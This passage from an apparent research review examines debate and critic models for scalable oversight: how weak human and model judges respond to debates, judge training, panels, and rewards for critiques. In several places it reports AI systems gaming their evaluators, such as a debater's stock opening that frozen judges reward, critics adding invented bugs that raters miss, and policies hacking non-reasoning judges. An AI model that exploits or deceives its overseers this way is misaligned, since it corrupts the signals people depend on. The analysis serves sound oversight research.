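| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 18% | 10% |

On this measure, several models responded to debate at least as well as people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of its 16 wrong answers but switched from right to wrong on 11 of the 180 it had right, so its accuracy barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 appears to have responded worse than people. These shares are rough because each model had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct, and most questions appeared twice, once with each debater first.

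Of the five models' changes in accuracy after debate, only GPT-5.2's improvement is significant (*p* = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, which is just short of significance (*p* = .068), and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy, which is just significant (*p* = .041). The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, overstates the results for these five models.

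The instructions also make the comparison less direct. In the printed prompts, a model is first instructed to give only a choice and a confidence rating. After the debate, it is instructed to reason step by step, which could raise its accuracy without any help from the debaters. It is also instructed to consider its earlier answer and not to rely on general knowledge, which could lower its accuracy if it knows the answer. If the models in the table received these instructions, part of each change may be due to the prompt.

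Some of the questions may also be flawed. In the supersonic example, the statement labelled false is that the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and later gave up on it. But the US government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the programme in 1971. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no domain experts checked their statements.

### Giving a model a false belief

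Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs to the judge models so that they would start out wrong more often. In the main version, the system prompt told the model that it held a general belief and should respond "authentically from this perspective". Half of the judges got the true belief and half the false one, which lowered average accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54% for the five proprietary models.

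Debate then raised GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, both significant improvements. The other three barely changed on average, but two of them rose with a true belief and fell with a false one. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. GPT-5.2 went from 86.4% to 99.5% with a true belief and from 16.7% to 5.6% with a false one.

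Among people who started with the false general belief, 36% of wrong answers became right after the debate. For models with an assigned false belief, the share was 26% for GPT-4o, 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 4% for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 had corrected 43% of its wrong answers when it had no assigned belief, so it clearly could follow the debates. An assigned belief is an instruction, and GPT-5.2 is probably good at following instructions. The prompt lets the judge revise its belief if the debate gives "sufficiently strong reasons", but Carro and colleagues accept that a model may see this as conflicting with the order to respond from the assigned perspective. A person who mistakenly thinks that nobody has built a quantum computer has no such conflict. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prompt can make a judge unresponsive, but much weaker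 evidence about how a model would treat a mistake of its own.

Rahman and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar method. They gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and these judges reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models already knew.

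### Small models and the order of the arguments

The three open-weight judges most resemble the small models that researchers often use as weak judges, and all three did worse after reading a debate. Without assigned beliefs, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a significant drop. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, but neither of these drops is significant.

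Much of the problem came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% of the time when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Gemma therefore chose the first argument about 70% of the time, and slightly more often when it supported the false statement. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order in the one condition where Carro and colleagues made the comparison.

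The Youden index makes the consequence for training clearer. When a judge chooses between a true and a false statement, and each comes first equally often, the index is twice the accuracy minus one. It is 0.26 for Llama, −0.05 for Gemma, 0.15 for people and 0.81 for GPT-5.2. Because Gemma's index is close to zero, debaters trained on its verdicts would learn nothing about honesty, and if one side always spoke first, it would win most of the time because of the speaking order.

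By the same measure, GPT-5.2 would give debaters a far clearer reward for defending the truth than people would. But most of its advantage comes from being able to answer the questions before the debate, and it would lose that advantage on the kind of problem developers want to use debate for.

Qwen2.5-7B did much better in the COVID-19 study, where it reached 70.7% after debate, 19 points more than after consultancy. The debaters there had reference documents to quote, which gave the judge new facts, whereas the debaters in the later study had to rely on what they already knew.

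### Panels of people and panels of models

Among people, the best results came from combining several judges' answers by vote. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted their individual answers as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improvements are significant (*p* = .028).

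The two methods differ by only two groups, 47 right instead of 45. Weighted voting's lead over single judges, who were right 57.6% of the time, is also uncertain, at only about one standard error. Still, there is some reason to expect weighting to help, because people's confidence after a debate was somewhat related to their accuracy. Of the participants who judged alone or before a discussion, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher.

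Other participants discussed the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy didn't improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose by about 5 points.

None of the panel methods significantly improved the models' accuracy over the whole process. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with simple voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting, and panels of seven were not significantly better. Making three copies agree on an answer significantly lowered accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

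The design left voting little chance to help, though. Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs so that half of the panels had a majority of one for the true belief and the other half had a majority of one for the false belief, which built in an average accuracy near 50%. With simple voting among three judges, the panels with a true majority were right 95.5% of the time after the debate, and those with a false majority were right 12.1% of the time.

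Theoretical arguments for juries depend on judges who make different mistakes, and copies of one model with the same assigned belief mostly make the same ones. Mixed panels showed some promise. Seven judges drawn from five models were 61.3% accurate before reading a debate, 58.3% after reading it, and 64.3% after discussing it (*p* = .006 for the rise after discussion), a net gain of 3 points. The judges also had different demographic personas, so it is hard to say what helped. Panels of models without assigned beliefs remain untested here, as does voting in mixed panels.

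### Letting the experts settle it first

If a weak judge can't decide between two arguments, another option is to give it less to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol based on human mediation. Two strong models, called consultants, separately answer a difficult multiple-choice question. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the specific points of conflict, assesses who has the better case on each, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They repeat this for up to five turns or until they agree. A weaker model then reads their final answers and reasoning and gives the verdict.

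One printed question asks for an intermediate step in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, which is correct because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, and GPT-4o chose 6. In the debate, GPT-4o had to defend 6 for five rounds, and its supposed solution, 3 × 7 + 3, used only three of the four numbers. In the collaborative format, it could have given up that answer.

The main test used 620 questions on which the consultants disagreed and one of them was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right 62.1% of the time on average with the collaborative format and 49.2% with debate. Jiang and colleagues then compared three judges of different ability, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants. The weakest judge was 6.3 points more accurate with the collaborative format than with debate, but the two stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate with it.

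They explain this by saying that a weak judge finds it easier to verify an agreed answer than to settle a dispute. But their judge hardly verified anything. GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers the consultants agreed on, and more than a third of those it accepted were wrong. The choice of judge also made almost no difference in the collaborative format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, GPT-4o-mini scored 67.5% and Gemma 65.9% in that format, compared with 63.9% and 50.0% in debate. The weakest judge seems to gain most because the format replaces its judgment with the consultants'.

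A judge that always sided with the stronger consultant's first answer would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the new protocol. But Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each consultant was right about half the time. In that version, the collaborative format averaged about 59% and debate about 42%, so the consultants' discussion did reveal some of the truth.

Jiang and colleagues didn't train the consultants and assume they are honest. Training them on this judge's verdicts would lead to the problem of copied verdicts described in the previous section, and the consultants' quickest way to a high reward would be to agree on anything.

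### Using a small model in place of a person

A small model can therefore be a bad substitute for a human judge in several ways. It may keep a belief from its prompt, as GPT-5.2 did, although GPT-5.2 is not a small model. It may respond strongly to something irrelevant, as Gemma did to the order of the arguments. It may also accept whatever the experts agree on. If debate training stalls with such a judge, the same debaters might still have learned from human judges.

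Two judges can be similarly accurate without being interchangeable. In the COVID-19 study, people and GPT-4o without a persona were almost equally accurate after debate, at 70.1% and 69.8%, but they gave the same verdict only 67.9% of the time. Two judges with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree about 58% of the time. Even two people would sometimes disagree, but debaters trained on GPT-4o's verdicts would often get a reward that a person would have withheld.

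Human judges can be less accurate than the model they are checking. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and let them question GPT-3.5, whose own first answers were right 75% of the time. The participants' final answers were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model's. After the conversation, the odds they gave the model's answer had risen by a factor of about 4.5 on average when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. Showing them arguments for both answers beforehand made them defer less and helped when the model was wrong, but it had no clear overall benefit.

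Carro and colleagues didn't train their debaters either, so the arguments weren't optimised to exploit their readers. The critics in earlier sections became harsher and more misleading as they learned what worked on an AI judge. We don't know whether people would still give up wrong answers three times as often as right ones after a debater had practised on them.

A developer who wants to use a small model as a judge can at least compare it with human judges first. Both would judge the same debates, in both orders, and answer before and after reading each one. The test with sound objections and bluffs suggested earlier for the Gemini judge would also be useful here, because neither study varied argument quality this way. The model is a reasonable substitute if sound objections change its verdicts about as much as they change people's, and bluffs change its verdicts no more than they change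 people's.

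## Training the judge before the debaters

If a small model is a poor stand-in for people, a developer can try to train it to judge better before any debater learns from it. Guan and Hou's advice to train the estimator first rests on the same idea. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups worked towards training judges with QuALITY, a set of reading questions that Guan and Hou later used. Many of its passages are science-fiction stories, so general knowledge is little help to a judge who hasn't read them.

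### Arguments beside an open book

Judges in the first experiments saw the text briefly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers who knew the story argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, using up to three quotations. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, with the whole passage on screen. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

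The same group then added counter-arguments and raised the time limit to five minutes in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). When judges had little reason to abstain, they answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the passage and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read both rounds of argument, which wasn't a significant difference. These judges could look for the answer themselves, so they didn't depend much on the debaters.

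### People debating before people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge, except for the passages that the debaters quoted. They recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = .04), although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

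When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were 78% accurate after debate and 80% accurate after consultancy, which is not a clear difference. GPT-4 often repeated its quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges accepted that answer 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

The judges also gave probabilities, and were scored on the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges did worse than this after human consultancy, averaging −1.24, even though they were right three times out of four. The extra rounds lowered the average by at most about 0.2. Most of the loss came from confident mistakes, because giving the right answer a probability of 5% scores −4.3. The average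 after human debate was −0.89, but judges were still overconfident when they said they were more than 90% sure.

Some of the judges' mistakes looked fixable with practice. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or just after changing their minds, so the debaters had no chance to reply. Michael and colleagues showed them the right answer after every debate to help them improve, which was already a form of judge training.

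### A judge that learned alongside its debaters

Later that year, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reported training versions of Claude 2 as both debater and judge. Two copies of the debater each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Reinforcement learning rewarded each argument by how strongly the judge favoured its answer over the other. Meanwhile, the judge learned to predict the right answers to 1,586 training questions from the arguments.

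On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A "blind" judge, which received the same training but saw only the questions and answers, not the arguments, stayed at about 67%. It could only memorise the answers to the training questions. The arguments therefore added about 6 percentage points to the judge's accuracy at the start and nearly 11 at the end, which suggests the judge learned to make better use of them.

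In the comments, Radhakrishnan mentions another benefit of training the judge. In earlier runs without judge training, the debater learned a stock opening for wrong answers. It would say that the correct answer might look right "at first glance" but that a closer look favoured its own. The judge rewarded this opening, but the trick stopped mattering once the judge was learning too. This is probably because a judge that sees the right answers can learn that the opening tends to go with a wrong one, while a frozen judge keeps rewarding it.

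Training had improved the judge, but stronger debaters had no clear effect on its accuracy in this experiment.

### More persuasive debaters, more accurate verdicts

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found this support without training any models. They made debaters more persuasive mainly by sampling up to 16 arguments and keeping the one a judge model rated highest. A program marked which quotations actually came from the story.

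| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

As the debaters became more persuasive, the model judge became more accurate. The debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate.

Khan and colleagues also had different models judge the same debates. More capable judges separated good debaters from bad ones more clearly, producing a wider spread of Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 76% of the time, and a 50-point lead about 57%. If a weaker judge shrank a lead from 200 points to 50, the better debater would still win more often than it lost, but the reward for its better arguments would be much harder to distinguish from luck.

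The marked quotations were essential. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right.

### What was wrong with the untrained judge

The comparison with consultancy had a weakness. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recalls that the model judge in those experiments agreed with the consultant "like, 90 percent of the time". The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so even if the judge accepts every right answer, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones. This limits its accuracy to 60% and its Youden index to 0.2, so almost any other method would look better than consultancy.

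A judge that accepts nearly every argument regardless of quality also gives the consultant little to learn from, because its few rejections are mostly due to chance.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found the same tendency in an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge, which agreed with the consultant 72% of the time even before they trained the consultant to persuade it. Agreeableness matters less in debate, where the judge hears both sides. But GPT-4-Turbo was also overconfident, and its stated probabilities clustered near 0% and 100%. If a judge assigns 99% probability to a debater's answer after both a decent argument and an excellent one, the debater can't learn which argument was better.

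### Training on people's verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two earlier projects. They trained it to reproduce the human judge's verdict and confidence rather than the correct answer, and roughly 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong. They measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to each debater's name, which was better calibrated than asking it for a number. On transcripts held back from training, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original model.

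They emphasise that the later gains needed no ground-truth labels. This is true of the debaters' training, but the human judges had learned from correct answers. Michael and colleagues' judges saw the answer after every debate, and Khan and colleagues gave theirs feedback during initial training. The human judges' labels therefore partly and indirectly reflected the correct answers.

### From a probability to a preference

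The debaters were copies of a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. They first learned to imitate existing debate transcripts and then trained with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and trains the model to make that response more likely relative to the other.

Arnesen and colleagues got the pairs by having one debater write two speeches at each of its two turns, which split the debate into four possible endings. The judge gave a confidence for each ending. A final speech's score was the judge's confidence at its ending, and an opening speech's score was the average for the two endings that followed from it.

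Ordinary DPO would record only which speech scored higher. Arnesen and colleagues kept the size of the difference by turning the two scores, *c*₁ and *c*₂, into a target probability that the first speech is better:

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−7(*c*₁ − *c*₂)))

Scores of 0.90 and 0.50 give a target of 94%, 0.70 and 0.60 give 67%, and 0.61 and 0.60 give only 52%. The debater learns a lot from a large difference in scores and almost nothing from a tiny one, whereas GRPO might have magnified the tiny one. Calibration mattered here because the method relies on the size of the judge's confidence and makes sense only if that confidence is meaningful.

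Using the judge's confidence seems to have helped. In preliminary runs, two other ways of using it produced debaters that beat those trained with ordinary DPO 71% and 67% of the time. The formula above did slightly better than both.

### More quotation, little sign of refutation

After training, the debater won 67% of its debates against versions from other stages of training, up from 31%. The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained debater faced each other than when two copies of the untrained one did. The reported *p*-value, below one in a million, probably overstates the certainty, because the test set had only 433 questions and every version debated the same ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the gain modest. Training also made consultants more convincing, but it did not make the judge more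 accurate.

Most visibly, the trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. Trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves; 98% of the material they quoted in their second speeches came from their first. The debaters' win rates with the trained judge also correlated at 0.98 with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so more of what they had learned probably worked only on the judge they were trained with.

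The debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered much less. Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge speeches from two consultants, one for each answer, who hadn't read each other's speeches. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. Debates with only one turn, where nobody could reply, helped the judge as much as debates with two. So most of the benefit came from giving the judge evidence for both answers. That is valuable when the judge can't see the story, but on visible-text tasks, such as those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge already has the evidence.

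The experiment can't show how much of the 4 points came from training the judge, because there was no matching run with debaters trained against the original GPT-4-Turbo. The debaters also had to defend assigned answers, so their training could make the judge more accurate but couldn't teach them to find the right answers themselves. In his talk, Michael calls this a gap and adds that models weren't yet very good at judging or debating.

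Hidden-text debates continued after 2024, for example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). But the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Wells and colleagues used visible mathematics problems instead and measured the proposer's accuracy. They also went back to judges that hadn't been trained for the role, so nobody has yet combined this newer design with a judge trained on debates.

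### How a trained judge ages

A trained judge works best on the kind of text it was trained on. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on transcripts in which the consultants were people or GPT-4-Turbo. When the judge first read the less capable Llama consultant, it agreed with the consultant only 36% of the time, although the consultant was right half the time. The researchers suspect this was partly because the text was unfamiliar.

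Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They divided the models that wrote answers into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and a strong, mostly newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained three models, each in three ways, to pick the correct one of two answers. All nine judges trained on the weak group's answers did worse on the strong group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

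Much of the problem was that the first judges' training was out of date. Training judges on strong answers raised their accuracy on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The strong group's mistakes may be harder to spot, but that alone would have made strong answers harder than weak ones for these retrained judges too, and eight of the nine did better on the strong answers.

A judge trained on weak answers doesn't always have to be retrained from scratch to judge strong ones. Singh and colleagues continued training such judges on strong answers. The table shows how many points lower each judge scored than a new judge trained only on strong answers, when both judged strong answers.

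| Judge | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-24B | 4.4 | 0.7 |

Further training recovered about half the loss for the Llama judge and most or all of it for the other two. This test covered only mathematics and judges trained with DPO.

These answers came from models that weren't trying to fool the judge. A debater in training adapts to the judge's mistakes, so a judge would probably go out of date faster in debate training than these figures suggest.

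### Updating the judge during training

Several 2026 experiments outside debate compared fixed and updated evaluators. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write difficult tasks and another to answer them, with a third model as judge. When the judge was also trained in every round, scores rose through all ten rounds. With a frozen judge, they kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues think the frozen judge could no longer tell the answering model's answers apart well enough, so the rewards differed too little for the model to learn from them.

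The judge's updates need answers from the current model. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), training the evaluator on these answers worked better than training it on more of the original model's answers, which could even make the evaluator worse. A critic's feedback can also become outdated as the agent changes. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes agents that learn from a critic's written advice in simulated environments. Freezing the critic lowered the agents' final performance, and in two environments they did worse than agents trained without a critic.

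A fixed judge doesn't always fail quickly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared trained judges that reason before scoring with ones that don't. Models trained against the non-reasoning judges hacked them severely. Models trained against the reasoning judges kept improving according to a stronger judge, and their improvement suddenly accelerated after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the stronger judge was also a language model, so the acceleration could partly reflect a trick that worked on both judges.

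### Questions without known answers

Training a judge to recognize the truth requires questions with known answers, but developers want to use debate on questions that nobody can answer reliably. The judge's skill therefore has to carry over from the first kind of question to the second.

Radhakrishnan proposed a way to test this. A developer would train a judge and debaters on several tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and train new debaters on a task the judge had never seen. The developer would also have the answers to the new task, but would use them only to check the verdicts. None of the QuALITY studies ran this test. Their judges faced new questions, but of the same kind and with the same sort of evidence.

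Singh and colleagues found that judges were less accurate on answers to unfamiliar questions than on new answers to familiar ones in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. Some of the judges' apparent skill may have come from remembering solutions, as it did for Radhakrishnan's blind judge.

*J-Zero* does not need known answers because it assumes which of two responses is better based on how each was produced. It assumes that the answering model's response is better than one from the model that writes the tasks, and that an answer built up from smaller subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude agreed with the first 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with the second only 21% of the time in the first round, but roughly 70% to 80% towards the end.

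These assumed labels could be risky in debate training. If the answering model has learned a trick that the judge favors, the first kind of pair will label responses with the trick as better and train the judge to favor it more. Known answers work against this, as they apparently did for the stock opening in the Claude 2 experiment. The second kind of pair may help if the single attempt contains the trick and the built-up answer doesn't.

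A compromise would be to include some questions with known answers throughout training and update the judge on them as the debaters change. Egashira and colleagues' results with an occasional perfect checker are encouraging, although preventing a collapse took much more frequent checks. However, this works only if the debaters use the same tricks whether or not the answer is known. Debaters that could recognise the questions with known answers might learn to argue honestly on those and use their tricks only on the rest.

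## Critics rewarded for what the recipient does with the critique

A critic can learn without an opposing debater, as long as something scores its critiques. Developers have tried three kinds of score. A person can rate the critique itself. A reader can judge the answer after reading the critique, and the critic earns a reward if the verdict is right. Or a model can revise the answer using the critique, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is right. In each case, the critic learns only from what the recipient notices or uses.

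### Critiques that people rate

Early critic models learned by imitation, without any reward. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to imitate human critiques of short summaries. To check that the critiques pointed to real flaws, they had writers deliberately hide a flaw in some summaries. Other people found the hidden flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with model-written critiques. The models were better at classifying answers as flawed or not than at writing critiques that identified the flaws, which suggests that they detected more flaws than they described. This gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

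Two years later, OpenAI added a reward for the critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into each of a set of programs written by ChatGPT and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They then rated several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a reward model on the contractors' overall ratings and used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning.

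CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. When CriticGPT found a problem in ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated flawless, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

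The difficulty was false alarms, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug but also to include a quibble or an invented bug. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing among them with a bonus for each passage of code criticised. They don't know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough as the model's own, with fewer invented bugs.

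Human ratings discourage invented bugs only if the raters notice them. Suppose the critic gains one point for each extra claim about a real bug and loses one point for each invented bug the rater spots. If 20% of the extra claims are real and the rater spots every invented one, the critic loses an average of 0.6 points per extra claim. If the rater spots only one invented bug in five, the critic gains an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04 points per extra claim. Training would then encourage the critic to add these claims even though 80% of them are false.

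The inserted bugs helped because raters then knew at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Raters agreed less when they had no description of a known bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the less consistent ratings produced a worse reward model. But the description covers only the known bug, so it doesn't make false claims about other parts of the program easier to check.

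### Right verdicts and better revisions

Rewarding a critic based on the reader's verdict avoids the need to rate critiques. Kenton and colleagues used this kind of reward when they trained a critic to convince their frozen judge. However, a reader can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If a program is faulty, a critique that invents a bug and gets the program rejected receives the same reward as one that finds the real bug.

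A revision is usually a stricter test of a critique than a verdict is, because fixing a nonexistent bug is unlikely to repair a program. But a true criticism gets no reward if the reviser can't act on it. Both rewards also need known answers, or some other way to check whether the verdict or revision is right.

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained mathematics critics partly by rewarding them for the revisions their critiques led to. It first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to imitate about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, this raised the share of solutions the critic judged correctly from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the critiques barely helped the model that had written the solutions, whose accuracy was 14.4% on its first attempts and 15.0% after revising.

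They then turned to reinforcement learning, with this reward:

*R* = *m* + λ*s*

Here *m* is 1 if the critic correctly says whether the solution is right, and 0 otherwise. The second term, *s*, is the share of revised solutions that are correct, and it counts only when the original solution was wrong and the critic said so. The weight λ sets how much the revisions matter.

For each solution, the critic wrote eight critiques, which GRPO compared with one another. Generating revisions takes a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues set λ to 0 for the first 600 steps and trained only on the critic's verdicts. For the next 300 steps they set λ to 1 and had the original model write eight revisions for each critique.

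The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-14B got right after one round of critique and revision. OlympiadBench is another set of competition problems.

| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Imitation only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Then more verdict reward | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
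| Or verdict and revision reward | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The last two rows are alternatives that start from the same critic, so the revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points. Rewarding verdicts alone produced most of the improvement over imitation. With a stronger model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the revision reward raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 but slightly lowered it on the other two tests. Differences this small are uncertain because each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

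Verdict training probably helped in two ways. The reviser tries again only when the critic rejects a solution, so with better verdicts it revises more of the wrong solutions and fewer of the right ones. The critic also started to work through the problems at length. Across all of reinforcement learning, the Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500.

A critic that works out the answer could pass it on to the reviser. Tang and colleagues removed from the imitation data critiques that risked giving away the solution, but their reward formula does not penalize the critic for giving it away. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the critic solving the problem itself, which would be little evidence that it had learned to explain mistakes.

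### Good feedback that models don't fully use

Training on revisions works only if the reviser responds to good advice. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions. A solver model attempted a question, and GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake after each wrong answer, for up to ten rounds. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but a filter masked the final answer in its feedback.

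Each solver's target was the accuracy it would have reached by using all the good feedback. The five solvers, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 models, usually improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below their targets. On AIME 2024, even the best were 15% to 25% below target.

Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after the final round on four of the tasks. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to the feedback itself. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. The 100% figures are weaker evidence because they come from tests where few errors remained.

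Multiple-choice questions make the problem easier to see. GPQA, a graduate-level science test, has four options per question, so a solver that ruled out each wrong answer would be right by its fourth attempt. Yet Llama 4 Maverick got only about 86% right by the end when told only that its answer was wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues noticed on similar tests that models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

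More detailed feedback did raise Maverick's final accuracy, to 96.5% on GPQA and to 73.3% on AIME, where it was 26.7 points higher than with "wrong" alone. This is encouraging for critic training, which requires good critiques to lead to more correct revisions than poor ones do, as they clearly did for Maverick. The reviser doesn't have to use every good critique.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues couldn't explain the resistance. It wasn't clearly related to the solver's confidence, how familiar the subject was or how many steps a problem needed, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making the solver's answers more random helped very little. Having the solver generate 25 answers and discard those it had already tried helped more, but it still fell short of the target.

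*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found one possible cause in a different setting, with six small models using software tools. After a command failed, the models repeated it word for word on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from being able to see the failed command and copy it, and the wording of the error message mattered much less. A reviser that sees its old answer next to the critique may copy it for the same reason.

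### A reviser that never changes its answer

Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of one wrong solution. Four identify the error precisely, and four say only that the algebra looks doubtful. All eight correctly call the solution wrong, so each earns *m* = 1. With λ = 1, the rest of the reward depends on the reviser. The table gives the average reward for three invented revisers.

| Reviser | Correct after precise critique | Correct after vague critique | Reward, precise | Reward, vague |
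|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Starts again, ignoring the critique | 20% | 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Uses the critique | 50% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.1 |

With the reviser that never changes its answer, all eight critiques get a reward of exactly 1, so every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing. Precision raises the critic's reward only with the reviser that uses the critique.

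A reviser that starts again instead of using the critique is harder to detect because its accuracy improves. With eight revisions per critique, chance alone gives the rewards a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the critic learns from random variation, as it would with an unresponsive judge. To rule this out, researchers can compare revisions made after a critique with fresh attempts made without one.

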